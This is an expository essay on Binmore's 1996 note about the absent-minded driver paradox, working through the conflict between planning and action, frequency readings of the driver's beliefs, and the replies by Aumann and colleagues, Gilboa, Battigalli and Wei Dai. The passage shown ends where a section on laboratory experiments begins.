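# Binmore's "A Note on Imperfect Recall" and the absent-minded driver

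## The absent-minded driver and the conflict between plan and action

Ken Binmore's *A note on imperfect recall* (1996) appeared in a volume of essays honouring the economist Reinhard Selten. It answers the paradox of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle in game theory about a forgetful man whose best plan for getting home looks wrong to him once he is on the road. Other writers had used the puzzle to argue that Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability, a standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, is inadequate when its assumptions about knowledge fail. Binmore suggests that the puzzle is weaker evidence for this when the driver's uncertainties can be interpreted objectively, as frequencies.

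The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein set out the puzzle in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). The journal received the paper in September 1995, but Binmore's answer was published first.

### The trip and its tree

A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to take the highway and turn off at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. He knows that he cannot tell the two junctions apart and that, on reaching one, he will not remember whether he has already passed another. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that readers who find this hard to believe think of the seventeenth junction instead. The driver may not use any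 outside aid, such as a mark on the dashboard, to keep count.

Game theorists write such a problem in extensive form, as a tree of successive moves with payoffs at the ends. In the driver's tree, exiting at the first junction ends the trip with a payoff of 0, while continuing leads to the second junction, where exiting gives 4 and continuing gives 1. An information set is a group of points in the tree that the decision maker cannot tell apart when choosing. Both junctions are in the same information set, so any rule the driver adopts must treat them alike. He therefore cannot follow the rule he would like, which is to continue at the first junction and exit at the second.

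The tree also lets us define forgetting precisely. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, use essentially the same definition as Piccione and Rubinstein. Each point in the tree has a list of the information sets the decision maker met on the way there and what he did at each. He has perfect recall if, within every information set, all the points have the same list. If the lists differ within any set, he has lost information he once held, and his recall is imperfect. The driver's recall is imperfect because his list is empty at the first junction but contains one earlier visit and one decision to continue at the second.

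In most cases of imperfect recall, the situations a player confuses lie on different branches of the tree, so he can reach only one of them. Someone who picks one of two passwords and later forgets which he picked is in this position. The driver confuses two points on a single path. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absent-mindedness: one path through the tree passes through the same information set more than once. Harold Kuhn, who introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953, excluded such cases from his formulation. *Conditional Recall* (2025) places absent-mindedness within a later analysis, which splits perfect recall into three requirements: a player must remember his own moves, keep whatever knowledge he has had, and be able to tell past, present and future apart without ambiguity. The driver fails the third requirement because, when he thinks "this junction",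 he may be referring to one he has yet to reach or one he has already left.

### A driver without a coin

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise, so he must choose between two rules. "Exit" takes him off the highway at the first junction, for a payoff of 0, and "continue" takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. He therefore decides to continue while he is at the bar, the stage that Aumann, Hart and Perry call the planning stage in *The Absent-Minded Driver*.

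The action stage begins when he reaches a junction. He knows that his rule is to continue and that a driver with this rule meets both junctions, so he assigns probability 1/2 to being at each. Binmore examines what such a probability means. Exiting here yields 0 if this is the first junction and 4 if it is the second, an average of 2, while sticking to the plan yields 1, so he would rather exit.

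His reasoning goes in a circle. If he assumes that he exits at junctions, he cannot have got past the first one. He must therefore be at the first one, where he ought to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein point out this circularity themselves, and they think that the example has its full force in this version, where the driver cannot randomise. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they reject the suggestion that this version is of little interest. They argue that rational choice is always made from a given set of alternatives, and that it is not obvious that the set must include a randomising device.

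### A driver with a coin

Still, the conflict survives if the driver does have a coin, and one that he can weight as he likes. He can then follow a behavioural strategy, a rule that randomises afresh, with fixed probabilities, each time he reaches an information set. Let p be the probability that he continues at a junction. Seen from the bar, he ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1 − p, at home with probability p(1 − p) and at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

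0 · (1 − p) + 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin gives 5/4, which beats the certain motel.

The coin helps the driver only because he tosses it separately at each junction, which lets him act differently in two places that he cannot tell apart. A single toss at the bar, settling both junctions at once, could only mix a payoff of 0 with a payoff of 1. The mathematician John Isbell proved in 1957 that such tosses can help only a decision maker who is absent-minded. Without absent-mindedness, the expected payoff is linear in each probability that the decision maker sets, so some rule without randomising always does at least as well. The driver's expected payoff includes a p² term because he meets the same information set twice.

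At a junction the calculation changes. Let a be the probability that the driver gives to being at the first one. Piccione and Rubinstein allow him to reconsider the whole rule, that is, to pick a new p for this junction and for any that follows. If he is at the first junction, the trip ahead of him is the one he faced at the bar, worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, exiting pays 4 and continuing pays 1, so the new rule is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Altogether he expects

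a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = (7a − 3)/(6a), or p = 0 where that expression is negative. This agrees with the plan of 2/3 only if a = 1, meaning the driver is certain he is at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable in a man who continues two times out of three. He reaches the second junction on two-thirds of his trips, so they give it two-thirds of the weight of the first, which makes a = 3/5. The formula then yields p = 1/3, so he now wants to continue one time in three instead of the two in three he planned.

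The table compares the two points of view for several rules. The right-hand column is for a driver who set out with p = 2/3 and is thinking of switching.

| Probability of continuing, p | Expected payoff at the bar | Expected payoff at a junction, with a = 3/5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 8/5 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 9/5 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 7/4 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 8/5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The driver therefore expects to gain 1/5 by changing his rule, since the revised rule has an expected payoff of 9/5 and the old one 8/5, figures that Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, also gives. The revised rule has him exit more often, but not for certain. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, describe him at this point as drawn to leave the highway with probability 1, but on Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation that would gain him nothing, because exiting for certain is also worth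 8/5. If he had chosen the revised rule, p = 1/3, back at the bar, its expected payoff would have been 1, the same as driving straight to the motel.

In the row for p = 2/3, the plan's value also rises from 4/3 to 8/5, which is odd because the driver has not changed the plan and was sure all along that he would come to a junction. At the bar he would have considered a payoff of 4/3 fair compensation for calling off the trip, but at the junction he would refuse it. The value rises because a trip that reaches the second junction contributes two visits and a trip that ends in the disastrous area contributes one, so the better trips get more weight. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) conclude more generally that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information becomes available.

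### The rule that survives review

Piccione and Rubinstein call a rule time consistent if the driver, at any junction he reaches, could not raise his expected payoff by switching to a new rule from there on, given beliefs that fit the rule he has been following. Under a rule p, his probability of being at the first junction is a = 1/(1 + p), since the second junction gets p times the weight of the first. The best revision is then (4 − 3p)/6. The rule is time consistent if this equals p, which gives p = 4/9.

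So the only time-consistent rule is p = 4/9, or exiting with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff at the bar is 16/9 − 16/27 = 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 from the best plan and even less than the payoff from tossing a fair coin. If the driver starts at p = 2/3 and keeps revising his plan and adjusting his belief to fit, p moves to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, and converges to 4/9.

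With perfect recall, this conflict could not arise, because a rule is planning-optimal (it has the highest expected payoff when judged before the trip) if and only if it is time consistent. The absent-minded driver has exactly one planning-optimal rule and exactly one time-consistent rule, but they are different rules, so neither property implies the other.

In their reply Piccione and Rubinstein restate the difficulty with a computer program. The program works out the "rational" rule for problems like the driver's, and he runs it at each junction. One day somebody adds a line to it: type Y to carry out the result, or N to erase the program and from now on continue with some stated probability. If the program really does compute rational behaviour, the driver should presumably type Y whatever the stated probability is. But suppose that its output is 2/3 and that he believes he typed Y at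 any earlier junction. Then N promises him more for every stated probability strictly between 0 and 2/3. Only a program that continues with probability 4/9 gets a Y every time. (The reply has "continue" with probability 5/9 at this point, a slip for "exit"; a few pages earlier it has the rule the right way round. The original article contains a similar slip, where it once describes the best plan as exiting with probability 2/3.)

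Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that time consistency is a demanding standard. It assumes that the driver at one junction can fix what he will do at the next, which is naive if he foresees that he may change his mind again there. If he can change only what he does at the present junction, he has no reason to depart from the plan of 2/3. Much of the later argument is about whether he can also fix his action at the next junction.

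### Why this is not an ordinary change of mind

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the conflict to two principles that each look harmless. The first is that someone who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it when carrying it out, unless his information or tastes have changed. The driver's tastes have not changed, and he learns nothing new by reaching a junction, so he should keep to his plan. The second is that he should maximise his expected payoff at every moment, given his beliefs at that moment. If he does this, he departs from the plan.

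People often abandon good plans. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. Usually something has changed since the person made the plan. A man who resolves to save may spend instead because money in hand tempts him more than he expected or would have wished. In other cases, he has learned something new. A forgetful person who hears the outcome of a chance event, and knows he will soon forget it, may want to depart from his earlier plan while he still has the information. Neither explanation applies to the absent-minded driver. He wants the same thing at the junction as he wanted at the bar, and before he started the car he could have predicted every step of his reasoning at the junction.

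Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the planning-optimal rule "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They have no firm view about where the reasoning at the junction goes wrong, but they name the second principle as one possible source of the error. In Savage's theory, a state describes something that does not depend on what the decision maker does. "Being at the second junction" is not a state, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first. Milano and Perea add that the two junctions are not even exclusive alternatives, because any trip that includes the second has already included the first. A driver who weighs "first junction" against "second junction" and maximises over them is therefore applying Savage's theory outside the conditions Savage set for it.

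## Binmore's proposal: read the probabilities as frequencies

Binmore's answer, "A Note on Imperfect Recall", appears on pages 51 to 62 of *Understanding Strategic Interaction*, the volume in honor of Selten that Springer published in 1996. The ESRC Centre on Economics Learning and Social Evolution also issued it as an undated working paper. It was not among the replies that *Games and Economic Behavior* printed with Piccione and Rubinstein's article in 1997. This account relies on the abstract and other writers' reports, not the full text.

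In the abstract, Binmore calls the puzzle "less telling" on a frequency reading, but he does not say there that the conflict between plan and action goes away. Piccione and Rubinstein report that he also defends a rule other than the planning-optimal one as reasonable, but they do not name the rule. They say that Lipman (1997) argues in the same direction in *More Absentmindedness*, and in his case they do give a rule. If the driver assumes that whatever he picks at a junction he will also follow at any later one, only p = 4/9 is consistent with that assumption. Binmore may have had the same rule in mind, but their reply does not show whether he did.

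### Savage's condition

Savage's theory is about choice when nobody has supplied the probabilities. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains it through betting. If Alice's bets are consistent in the ways Savage's axioms require, she behaves as though she had given each state of the world a probability and were maximising her expected payoff. These probabilities are subjective, so somebody else who bets just as consistently may have different ones, and Alice's may even differ from the known odds at a roulette table.

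A problem in Savage's form is a table with acts as rows and states as columns. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use "rain" and "dry" as columns because carrying it does not affect the weather. Here is the same kind of table for a driver without a coin.

| | This is the first junction | This is the second junction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exit | 0 | 4 |
| Continue | 1 | 1 |

One entry is doubtful because continuing at the first junction leads to another choice, and pays 1 only if the driver continues there as well. The columns are a bigger problem. Savage's method requires a single set of probabilities for comparing the rows, but in this table the probabilities change with the row, which is why the driver's reasoning went in a circle. The probabilities are 1/2 each for a driver who continues at junctions, but 1 and 0 for a driver who exits.

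Because the columns also overlap, the probabilities the driver assigns them at the bar can add up to more than 1. At p = 2/3 they are 1 and 2/3, which add up to 5/3. Piccione and Rubinstein divide the first by this total to get their belief of 3/5. The step looks like Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new information, but they warn that the similarity is "only notational", since the denominator in Bayes' rule cannot exceed 1.

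Milano and Perea show how much the problem has to change to satisfy Savage. In one of their models the driver may be oblivious at a junction, in which case he drives straight on regardless of his plan and forgets the junction. The states are "oblivious at neither junction", "at the first only", "at the second only" and "at both", and his plan has no influence on which of them is true. A plan to exit gets him home if he is oblivious only at the first junction, and to the motel if he is oblivious at both. Otherwise it takes him into the disastrous area. So he should plan to exit if four times the probability of "first only", plus the probability of "both", is more than 1. When he notices a junction he can rule out "both", but the same inequality still determines whether he should exit, so he never wants to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver is different, because he notices every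 junction and merely cannot tell which one it is.

### Frequencies and small worlds

Binmore instead takes the probabilities from a record of what happens. In the 2017 paper, he distinguishes objective probabilities, which are long-run frequencies, from Savage's subjective ones and from logical ones, which would measure how far the evidence supports a proposition. He argues that each kind needs its own justification. For frequencies, simple counting provides the justification, as he shows with a die. Alice rolls it 6n times and wants to know how often she gets 3 or less when the result is odd. She deletes the even results, which leaves about 3n rolls. About 2n of those are a 1 or a 3, so the conditional probability is 2/3.

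We can also read the driver's 3/5 as a frequency. It is the share of his junction visits that occur at the first junction, which an observer could check by recording his visits. This share depends on how he drives, but it is still a frequency, and the record would reflect any change in his driving. This is presumably why Binmore thinks the puzzle is less telling, since a number taken from a record does not need Savage's axioms to justify it, and the driver's failure to meet Savage's assumptions therefore matters less.

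Binmore returns to a similar theme in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), where he argues that Savage meant the theory only for a "small world", in which one can always consider the possible consequences before acting. In a large world, some problems can't be considered until they arise. The 2017 paper adds that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world. To build consistent beliefs, Alice has to imagine in advance every piece of information she might receive and adjust her opinions until they fit together. She can't do that for the future of science or the economy.

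The driver's problem is a small world. It is a game with one player, two junctions and three endings, and he can think all of it through at the bar. Binmore does not discuss the driver in the 2017 paper, but he remarks there that a game is a small world almost by definition. The driver's trouble therefore can't be explained by saying that he lives in a large world. The connection between the 1996 note and the later work is that in both, Binmore asks whether the conditions of Savage's theory hold before using it.

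### Nine hundred trips

The following example, which is added here and is not Binmore's, shows the driver's probabilities as frequencies. Suppose he makes 900 trips, continuing at each junction with probability p = 2/3, and the outcomes match the probabilities exactly. He takes the first exit on 300 trips and reaches the second junction on the other 600. From there he gets home 200 times and ends up at the motel 400 times. His total payoff is 200 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 1,200, or 4/3 per trip.

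These trips contain 900 visits to the first junction and 600 to the second, so 3/5 of visits are at the first. We can assign each of the 1,500 visits the final payoff of its trip. Every trip that ends at home or at the motel is counted twice, so the payoffs total 2,400 and average 1.6 per visit. The table shows the same calculation for two other rules, again with 900 trips each.

| p | Disaster, home, motel | Payoff per trip | Visits to first and second junction | Payoff averaged over visits |
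| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3 | 300, 200, 400 | 1.33 | 900 and 600 | 1.60 |
| 1/2 | 450, 225, 225 | 1.25 | 900 and 450 | 1.67 |
| 1/3 | 600, 200, 100 | 1.00 | 900 and 300 | 1.50 |

If the driver switches to p = 1/3 at every visit, hoping to raise his average payoff over visits from 1.6 to 1.8, even that average falls to 1.5. The share of visits at the first junction rises to 3/4, so the belief on which he based the switch is no longer correct.

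The figure of 9/5 is still an average payoff over the record of 1,500 visits at p = 2/3. It is what the driver can expect if one visit is picked at random and he follows the new rule from there to the end of that trip. He can expect 1 from the first junction and 3 from the second, and the record contains 900 visits to the first and 600 to the second, so the weighted average is 9/5. A driver therefore gains by switching at one visit in a long record, but not by switching whenever he reaches a junction.

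The middle row of the table has the best average over visits. The exact maximum is at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, which is the rule Milano and Perea recommend in their other model. That model gives every trip two time periods, even if the driver has left the highway by the second. In the count above, this makes 1,800 periods. Seeing a junction rules out the 300 in which he is on the road into the disastrous area, leaving 1,500. On this view, the driver learns something when he sees a junction, and he reaches the belief of 3/5 by ordinary deletion, as Alice does. But he earns only about 1.28 a trip by following their rule, against 1.33 by following the plan.

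### Payoff per trip and payoff per visit

Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern (1997) study this gap between the two averages in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*. They argue that the expected value of a game is not well defined for an absent-minded player in the middle of it unless one adds assumptions. They find reasonable assumptions under which no inconsistency arises. Other assumptions support Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation but, in Grove and Halpern's view, also make the result no longer seem paradoxical.

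Piccione and Rubinstein describe their method as assigning probabilities to pairs, each made up of an ending and a junction on the way to it. There are five pairs, because the disastrous area has one junction on the way to it and the other two endings have two each. One way to assign the probabilities is to divide each ending's probability equally among its junctions. The motel's 4/9 then becomes 2/9 for each junction, and the expected payoff at a junction is 4/3, the same as at the bar. Another way is to give every pair the full probability of its ending, then scale the results so that they sum to 1. This produces the visit frequencies and an expected payoff of 8/5.

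The right average depends on how often the bet is made. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues remove the driver's choice. A passenger sits in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two junctions, which he cannot tell apart. For $30 he can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. Over four typical trips, the car takes the first exit twice, takes the second exit once, and passes both once. If he buys at the start of each trip, he spends $120 and wins $100, a loss of $5 a trip. If he buys at every junction, he spends $180 on six tickets and wins $200, a gain of $5 a trip. He is right to refuse the ticket at the start but buy it at a junction, because buying at every junction gives him two tickets on the winning trip.

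However, the driver gets home only once per trip. Suppose that at every junction someone offers him 1.5 to call off the rest of the trip. If he weights the junctions by how often he visits them, he values the trip at 1.6, so he refuses and keeps earning an average of 4/3 per trip. If he always accepted, he would stop at the first junction and earn 1.5 per trip. The frequencies behind his refusal are correct, but they give his loss from accepting at one visit and refusing at all the others, not the value of always accepting.

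### The conflict remains

The main objection to Binmore's suggestion is that the puzzle already uses frequencies. Piccione and Rubinstein define a consistent belief as the long-run proportion of visits that occur at a given junction when the decision maker faces the problem "again and again" under the same rule. Their 3/5 is therefore already an objective frequency in Binmore's sense, and a driver who holds that belief wants to abandon his plan.

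The version without a coin gives the same result. A driver who always continues makes 1,800 visits on 900 trips, half of them at each junction. Each trip has two visits and a payoff of 1, so the two averages are equal. His expected payoff is 2 if he exits at just one visit picked at random, but he gets 0 if he exits at every visit.

The objection is decisive against the hope that frequencies will dissolve the puzzle. It is weaker against Binmore's abstract, where he claims only that the puzzle becomes less telling. Frequencies do answer the complaint that the driver cannot legitimately assign probabilities to junctions. They also show that the driver cannot get the promised 9/5 by switching every time. But the notebook contains both averages, and the driver cannot learn from it whether his choice at a junction applies to that visit or to all of them.

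### Splitting a trip among its visits

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a rival way of forming the belief, which they call Z-consistency and also find reasonable. The driver keeps the probability each ending had at the bar and divides it equally among the junctions on the way to that ending. The first junction then gets probability 1 − p/2, which is 2/3 for the planned rule instead of 3/5.

The choice between the two rules also arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on the toss of a fair coin and never remembers an earlier waking. "Thirders" count wakings and give probability 1/3 to the side of the coin that means a single waking, while "halfers" keep it at 1/2. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) generalizes both rules. "Generalized thirding" gives a path through the tree more weight for each visit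 to the information set, while under "generalized double halving" only whether the path visits the set matters.

Changing only the belief does not save the plan. With a = 2/3, Piccione and Rubinstein's formula for the best revision gives p = 5/12, so the driver still wants to switch. Schwarz removes the conflict by also changing the probability that the coin sends the driver on at the first junction. A halfer who learns that he is at the first junction has ruled out being at the second, which he could have reached only if the coin had sent him on. Learning this therefore lowers his probability that the coin sends him on at the first junction, from 2/3 to 1/2 under the planned rule. He now gives the disastrous area a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as he did at the bar. Home and the motel also keep their old probabilities of 2/9 and 4/9, so the trip is again worth 4/3. The same happens for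 every p, provided he assumes that he will use the same coin at both junctions. Schwarz concludes that the puzzle is a reason to be a halfer, not to give up decision theory.

This works as arithmetic, but it does not fit well with Binmore's suggestion. In the 900 trips the driver tosses his coin 900 times at the first junction, and it sends him on 600 times. That is 2/3 of the tosses, whereas Schwarz's number is 1/2. Picking a trip at random and then one of its visits at random does give a frequency of 1/2. This selects a first-junction visit in 600 cases out of 900, and in 300 of those 600 the coin sends him on. So using frequencies does not decide between the two beliefs without specifying what to sample. The driver has to act at every visit, which favours counting them all.

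Betting arguments also support the frequency reading. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine that chance sends someone left or right with equal probability, and that he then meets one junction on the left or two identical-looking ones on the right. If he splits probabilities, he gives "left" 1/2 at each junction and accepts a bet that pays $1.10 on the left and costs $1 on the right. But on the right he accepts it twice and loses $2, so he loses 45 cents on average. Milano and Perea prove a related result for the driver. They let him bet at the bar, and again at each junction, on whether he avoids the disastrous area. He can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the odds he gives at a junction are twice those he gave at the bar. At p = 2/3 the odds must rise from 2:1 to 4:1, which matches the visit frequencies, since 1,200 of the 1,500 visits belong to trips that end at home or at the motel.

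Both arguments assume that he weighs each bet as if it were the only one. If a halfer realises that accepting at one junction means accepting at every junction he reaches, he will count the loss on the right as $2 and turn the bet down.

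## What the driver can change at a junction

When Piccione and Rubinstein's driver reconsiders, he picks a new rule for both the junction he is at and the next one. Aumann and colleagues accept that he should assign probability 3/5 to being at the first junction, but they deny that he can choose for any junction other than the one he is at. They find the example "provocative and worth having" and see no inconsistency in it. In their view, the driver has different things to consider at the bar and on the road, but the plan he made at the bar is still right when he reaches a junction.

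### The single-junction test

Their argument has two premises, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply. The first is that a driver at one junction can determine his action only there. The second is that the same reasoning applies at both junctions, and he knows it. The second premise lets him predict his behaviour at the other junction, but not control it. He takes that behaviour as fixed, works out what to do at his current junction, and checks that the answer matches what he assumed.

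A rule passes the single-junction test if the driver gains nothing by changing his action at the present junction alone, with his behaviour at the other held fixed. Under the plan, p = 2/3, he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first junction. Exiting gives him 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so he expects 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first junction, he will exit at the next with probability 1/3 and otherwise reach the motel, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing from the second is worth 1, so he expects 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 from continuing. Since the two actions are equally good, he gains nothing by changing p, and the plan passes.

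Switching to p = 1/3 seemed to raise the driver's expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5, but that gain depended entirely on his also exiting more often at the next junction. If he changes only what he does at this junction, his expected payoff is 8/5 whatever he chooses.

Continuing with probability 2/3 is the only rule that the driver would have no reason to depart from if he could change only his present action. Suppose he expects to continue with probability q at the other junction. Exiting here is then worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q), so continuing is better if q is below 2/3 and exiting is better if q is above it. At the time-consistent rule of 4/9, for example, exiting is worth about 1.23 and continuing about 2.15, so he would want to continue for certain.

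The test agrees with the plan because both depend on the slope of the same payoff curve. The advantage of continuing over exiting is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The numerator is the slope, at q, of the curve 4p − 3p² that the driver worked out at the bar, and the denominator is the average number of junctions he meets per trip. At the top of the curve the slope is zero, and so is the advantage. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in their original article that every planning-optimal rule passes the test in any decision problem of this kind, and Aumann and colleagues call the agreement "a general phenomenon". *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) uses a somewhat different analysis to reach much the same diagnosis, that the driver only seems to have a reason to drop his plan.

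The proof works only if the driver has the right belief about which junction he is at. If he divides each trip's probability equally among the junctions he reaches on it, he gives the first one 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would rather continue than follow the plan. Defending the plan this way therefore requires weighting the junctions by how often the driver visits them, and a frequency reading of the puzzle supports the same weighting.

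The arrangement of the information sets also matters. In the driver's tree, each junction belongs to exactly one set. A driver might instead recognise the first junction but be unable to tell, at the second, which one he has reached. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board studies variants in which the sets do not partition the junctions, and constructs one in which a planning-optimal rule fails the test.

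Without his coin, the driver has only two rules, and neither passes the test. A driver who always continues would still rather exit, and one who always exits would get home, for a payoff of 4, by continuing just this once. The test therefore doesn't help with the version that Piccione and Rubinstein find most puzzling.

### Passing the test and still doing badly

A rule can pass without being the best. With the payoffs changed to 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the end of the road, a driver who always exits earns 1. When he reaches a junction, he knows it is the first, and he expects to exit at the second if he continues. Continuing would therefore give him 0, so he exits and the rule passes. A driver who always continues earns 2, and his rule also passes, since exiting would give him 1 or 0.

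A third rule, continuing with probability 1/4, also passes the test. Under this rule, the driver gives the first junction a probability of 4/5, and both actions are worth 4/5 to him. But his expected payoff at the bar is 1 − p + 2p², which reaches its minimum of 7/8 at p = 1/4. The slope of a payoff curve is zero at a minimum as well as at an interior maximum, so the test cannot distinguish the worst rule from a best one.

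If someone has perfect recall, a rule that he cannot improve at any one information set, given sensible beliefs, is also the best rule overall. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this can fail with ordinary forgetting. In one of their examples, a person makes a choice, forgets it, and then makes a second choice. He can change only one choice at a time. He cannot improve the best combination this way, but he also cannot improve an inferior one, because he would have to change both choices to do so.

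The driver who always exits is stuck in the same way. He would gain by continuing at both junctions, but continuing at one while exiting at the other is the worst thing he can do. Aumann and colleagues conclude that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his two choices only at the planning stage. At the bar he can compare whole rules and choose the one that has a payoff of 2, but on the road he can only check whether he has a reason to depart from the rule he chose. This test is not meant for choosing a rule, so it would not help a driver who set out with a bad one.

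### Gilboa's two agents

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, drops the planning stage. He thinks it is right to model the driver as two agents with the same interests. Each is equally likely to act first, neither knows whether the other has already acted, and each takes the other's behaviour as given.

With the original payoffs, both agents get 0 if both exit, because whoever comes first takes the car into the disastrous area. If both continue, they reach the motel and get 1. If only one exits, he is equally likely to come first or second. They get 0 if he comes first, and they get home for 4 if he comes second, so the average is 2.

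| | The other agent exits | The other agent continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exit | 0 | 2 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 |

If the other agent continues with probability q, exiting is worth 2q and continuing is worth 2 − q. These are equal at q = 2/3, where both are worth 4/3. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing only its own. The only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike is therefore the driver's plan, with the same value it had at the bar.

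But the table also contains unequal equilibria, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Neither wants to change, and they earn 2 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver cannot achieve this. His best possible expected payoff is 4/3, and to do better he would need to know, at a junction, whether he is "the one who exits" today. Gilboa can exclude the unequal equilibria by requiring the agents to behave alike, which is reasonable if they are the same man. Piccione and Rubinstein's deeper complaint is that the game assumes the answer. It treats the driver as two people, neither of whom controls the other, so he cannot change his behaviour at a future junction. They also doubt that anyone would think about the trip this way.

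### One change of mind or several

Two other replies restrict replanning differently. In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) lets a decision maker change only her present action and her behaviour at information sets that the old plan would never have reached. He does so because a later self who notices nothing unusual will assume that the old plan is still in force. The driver's plan does reach his only information set, so he can change only his present action, as in the single-junction test.

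Joseph Halpern, also in 1997, proposed that a decision maker replans only on the first visit to an information set. The driver can then reason as if he were certainly at the first junction, and he again arrives at 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to make sense of. The driver might infer from his wish to change the plan that this must be his first opportunity, but it is then unclear what he should infer when he has no such wish, and why that should exclude the second junction.

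Against Battigalli, they argue that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but able to tell them whether to fire. Similarly, a driver might forget how many junctions he has passed but remember a decision to exit more often. The argument works less well for the driver, because if he remembers both the plan from the bar and a later decision to depart from it, he knows that he has already passed a junction, and the puzzle doesn't allow him to know that. Battigalli holds that any means of influencing later beliefs belongs in the description of the problem, and that adding it creates a different problem.

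Aumann and colleagues had called control over the other junction a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what mysterious process leads the driver to believe that his change of mind is "only a one shot event and is no evidence about future behavior". He will face identical circumstances at the next junction and will remember nothing that could make him reason differently, so if he has just found a good argument for exiting more often, he should expect to find it again. They consider the opposite assumption, that he will do at any later junction whatever he does now, equally natural, but they do not think either assumption is always valid.

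Much of the disagreement is about the difference between controlling a choice and having evidence about it. Aumann and colleagues are right that the driver's choice at this junction does not control his choice at the next, and Piccione and Rubinstein are right that it is evidence of what he will do there. But then it is also evidence of what he did at a junction he may already have passed, where he was in the same position and had the same thoughts. Piccione and Rubinstein leave this out of their calculation. Their driver keeps the belief of 3/5, which fits the old rule, while assuming that he will follow the new rule for the rest of the trip.

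If he applies the new rule to every junction, including any he has already passed, he is choosing a rule for the whole trip, as he did at the bar. Wei Dai defends this approach in a post on the forum LessWrong, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009). Wei Dai asks why Aumann and colleagues used a separate test for the action stage when the driver could remember the plan, or work it out again at each junction, and carry it out. In updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's own approach, the agent chooses the policy, or complete rule for responding to situations, that does best overall. Here the policy is a program that receives a random input at each junction and returns "exit" or "continue". The payoff is 0 if the first output is "exit", 4 if only the second is, and 1 if neither is. The average payoff over all inputs is highest if the program returns "exit" for one-third of them.

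*Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, a short entry on the same site, compares the puzzle with Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. The driver's two decisions are also correlated, but only because of his poor memory.

The table shows which rules survive under each assumption about what a new decision covers, for the original payoffs and for the payoffs of 1, 0 and 2.

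| A new decision applies to | Original payoffs | Original payoffs, no coin | Payoffs 1, 0 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This junction and any later one | p = 4/9 | none | p = 1 |
| This junction only | p = 2/3 | none | p = 0, 1/4 or 1 |
| Every junction on the trip | p = 2/3 | p = 1 | p = 1 |

The last column counts in Piccione and Rubinstein's favor. A driver who can commit himself at later junctions avoids the bad rule of always exiting, which passes the single-junction test. But the bottom row is the only one that lists the best plan alone in every column.

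The policy view has a drawback, which Wei Dai admits in the discussion below the post. The driver never uses the probability that he is at the first junction, and it seems odd that this has no bearing on what he does when he can sensibly ask about it and could bet on it. Anyone who thinks choices should be judged only by what they cause will also object that a driver at the second junction cannot affect what he did at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein never doubted that he should keep to the plan. They wanted to know what is wrong with the reasoning that leads him away from it, and the policy view replaces that reasoning without explaining the mistake.

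### Drivers in the laboratory

Three experiments have examined what people do in the driver's position. They show whether real people are drawn towards the exit, but they cannot show which rule is rational, since people may depart from a plan for good or bad reasons.

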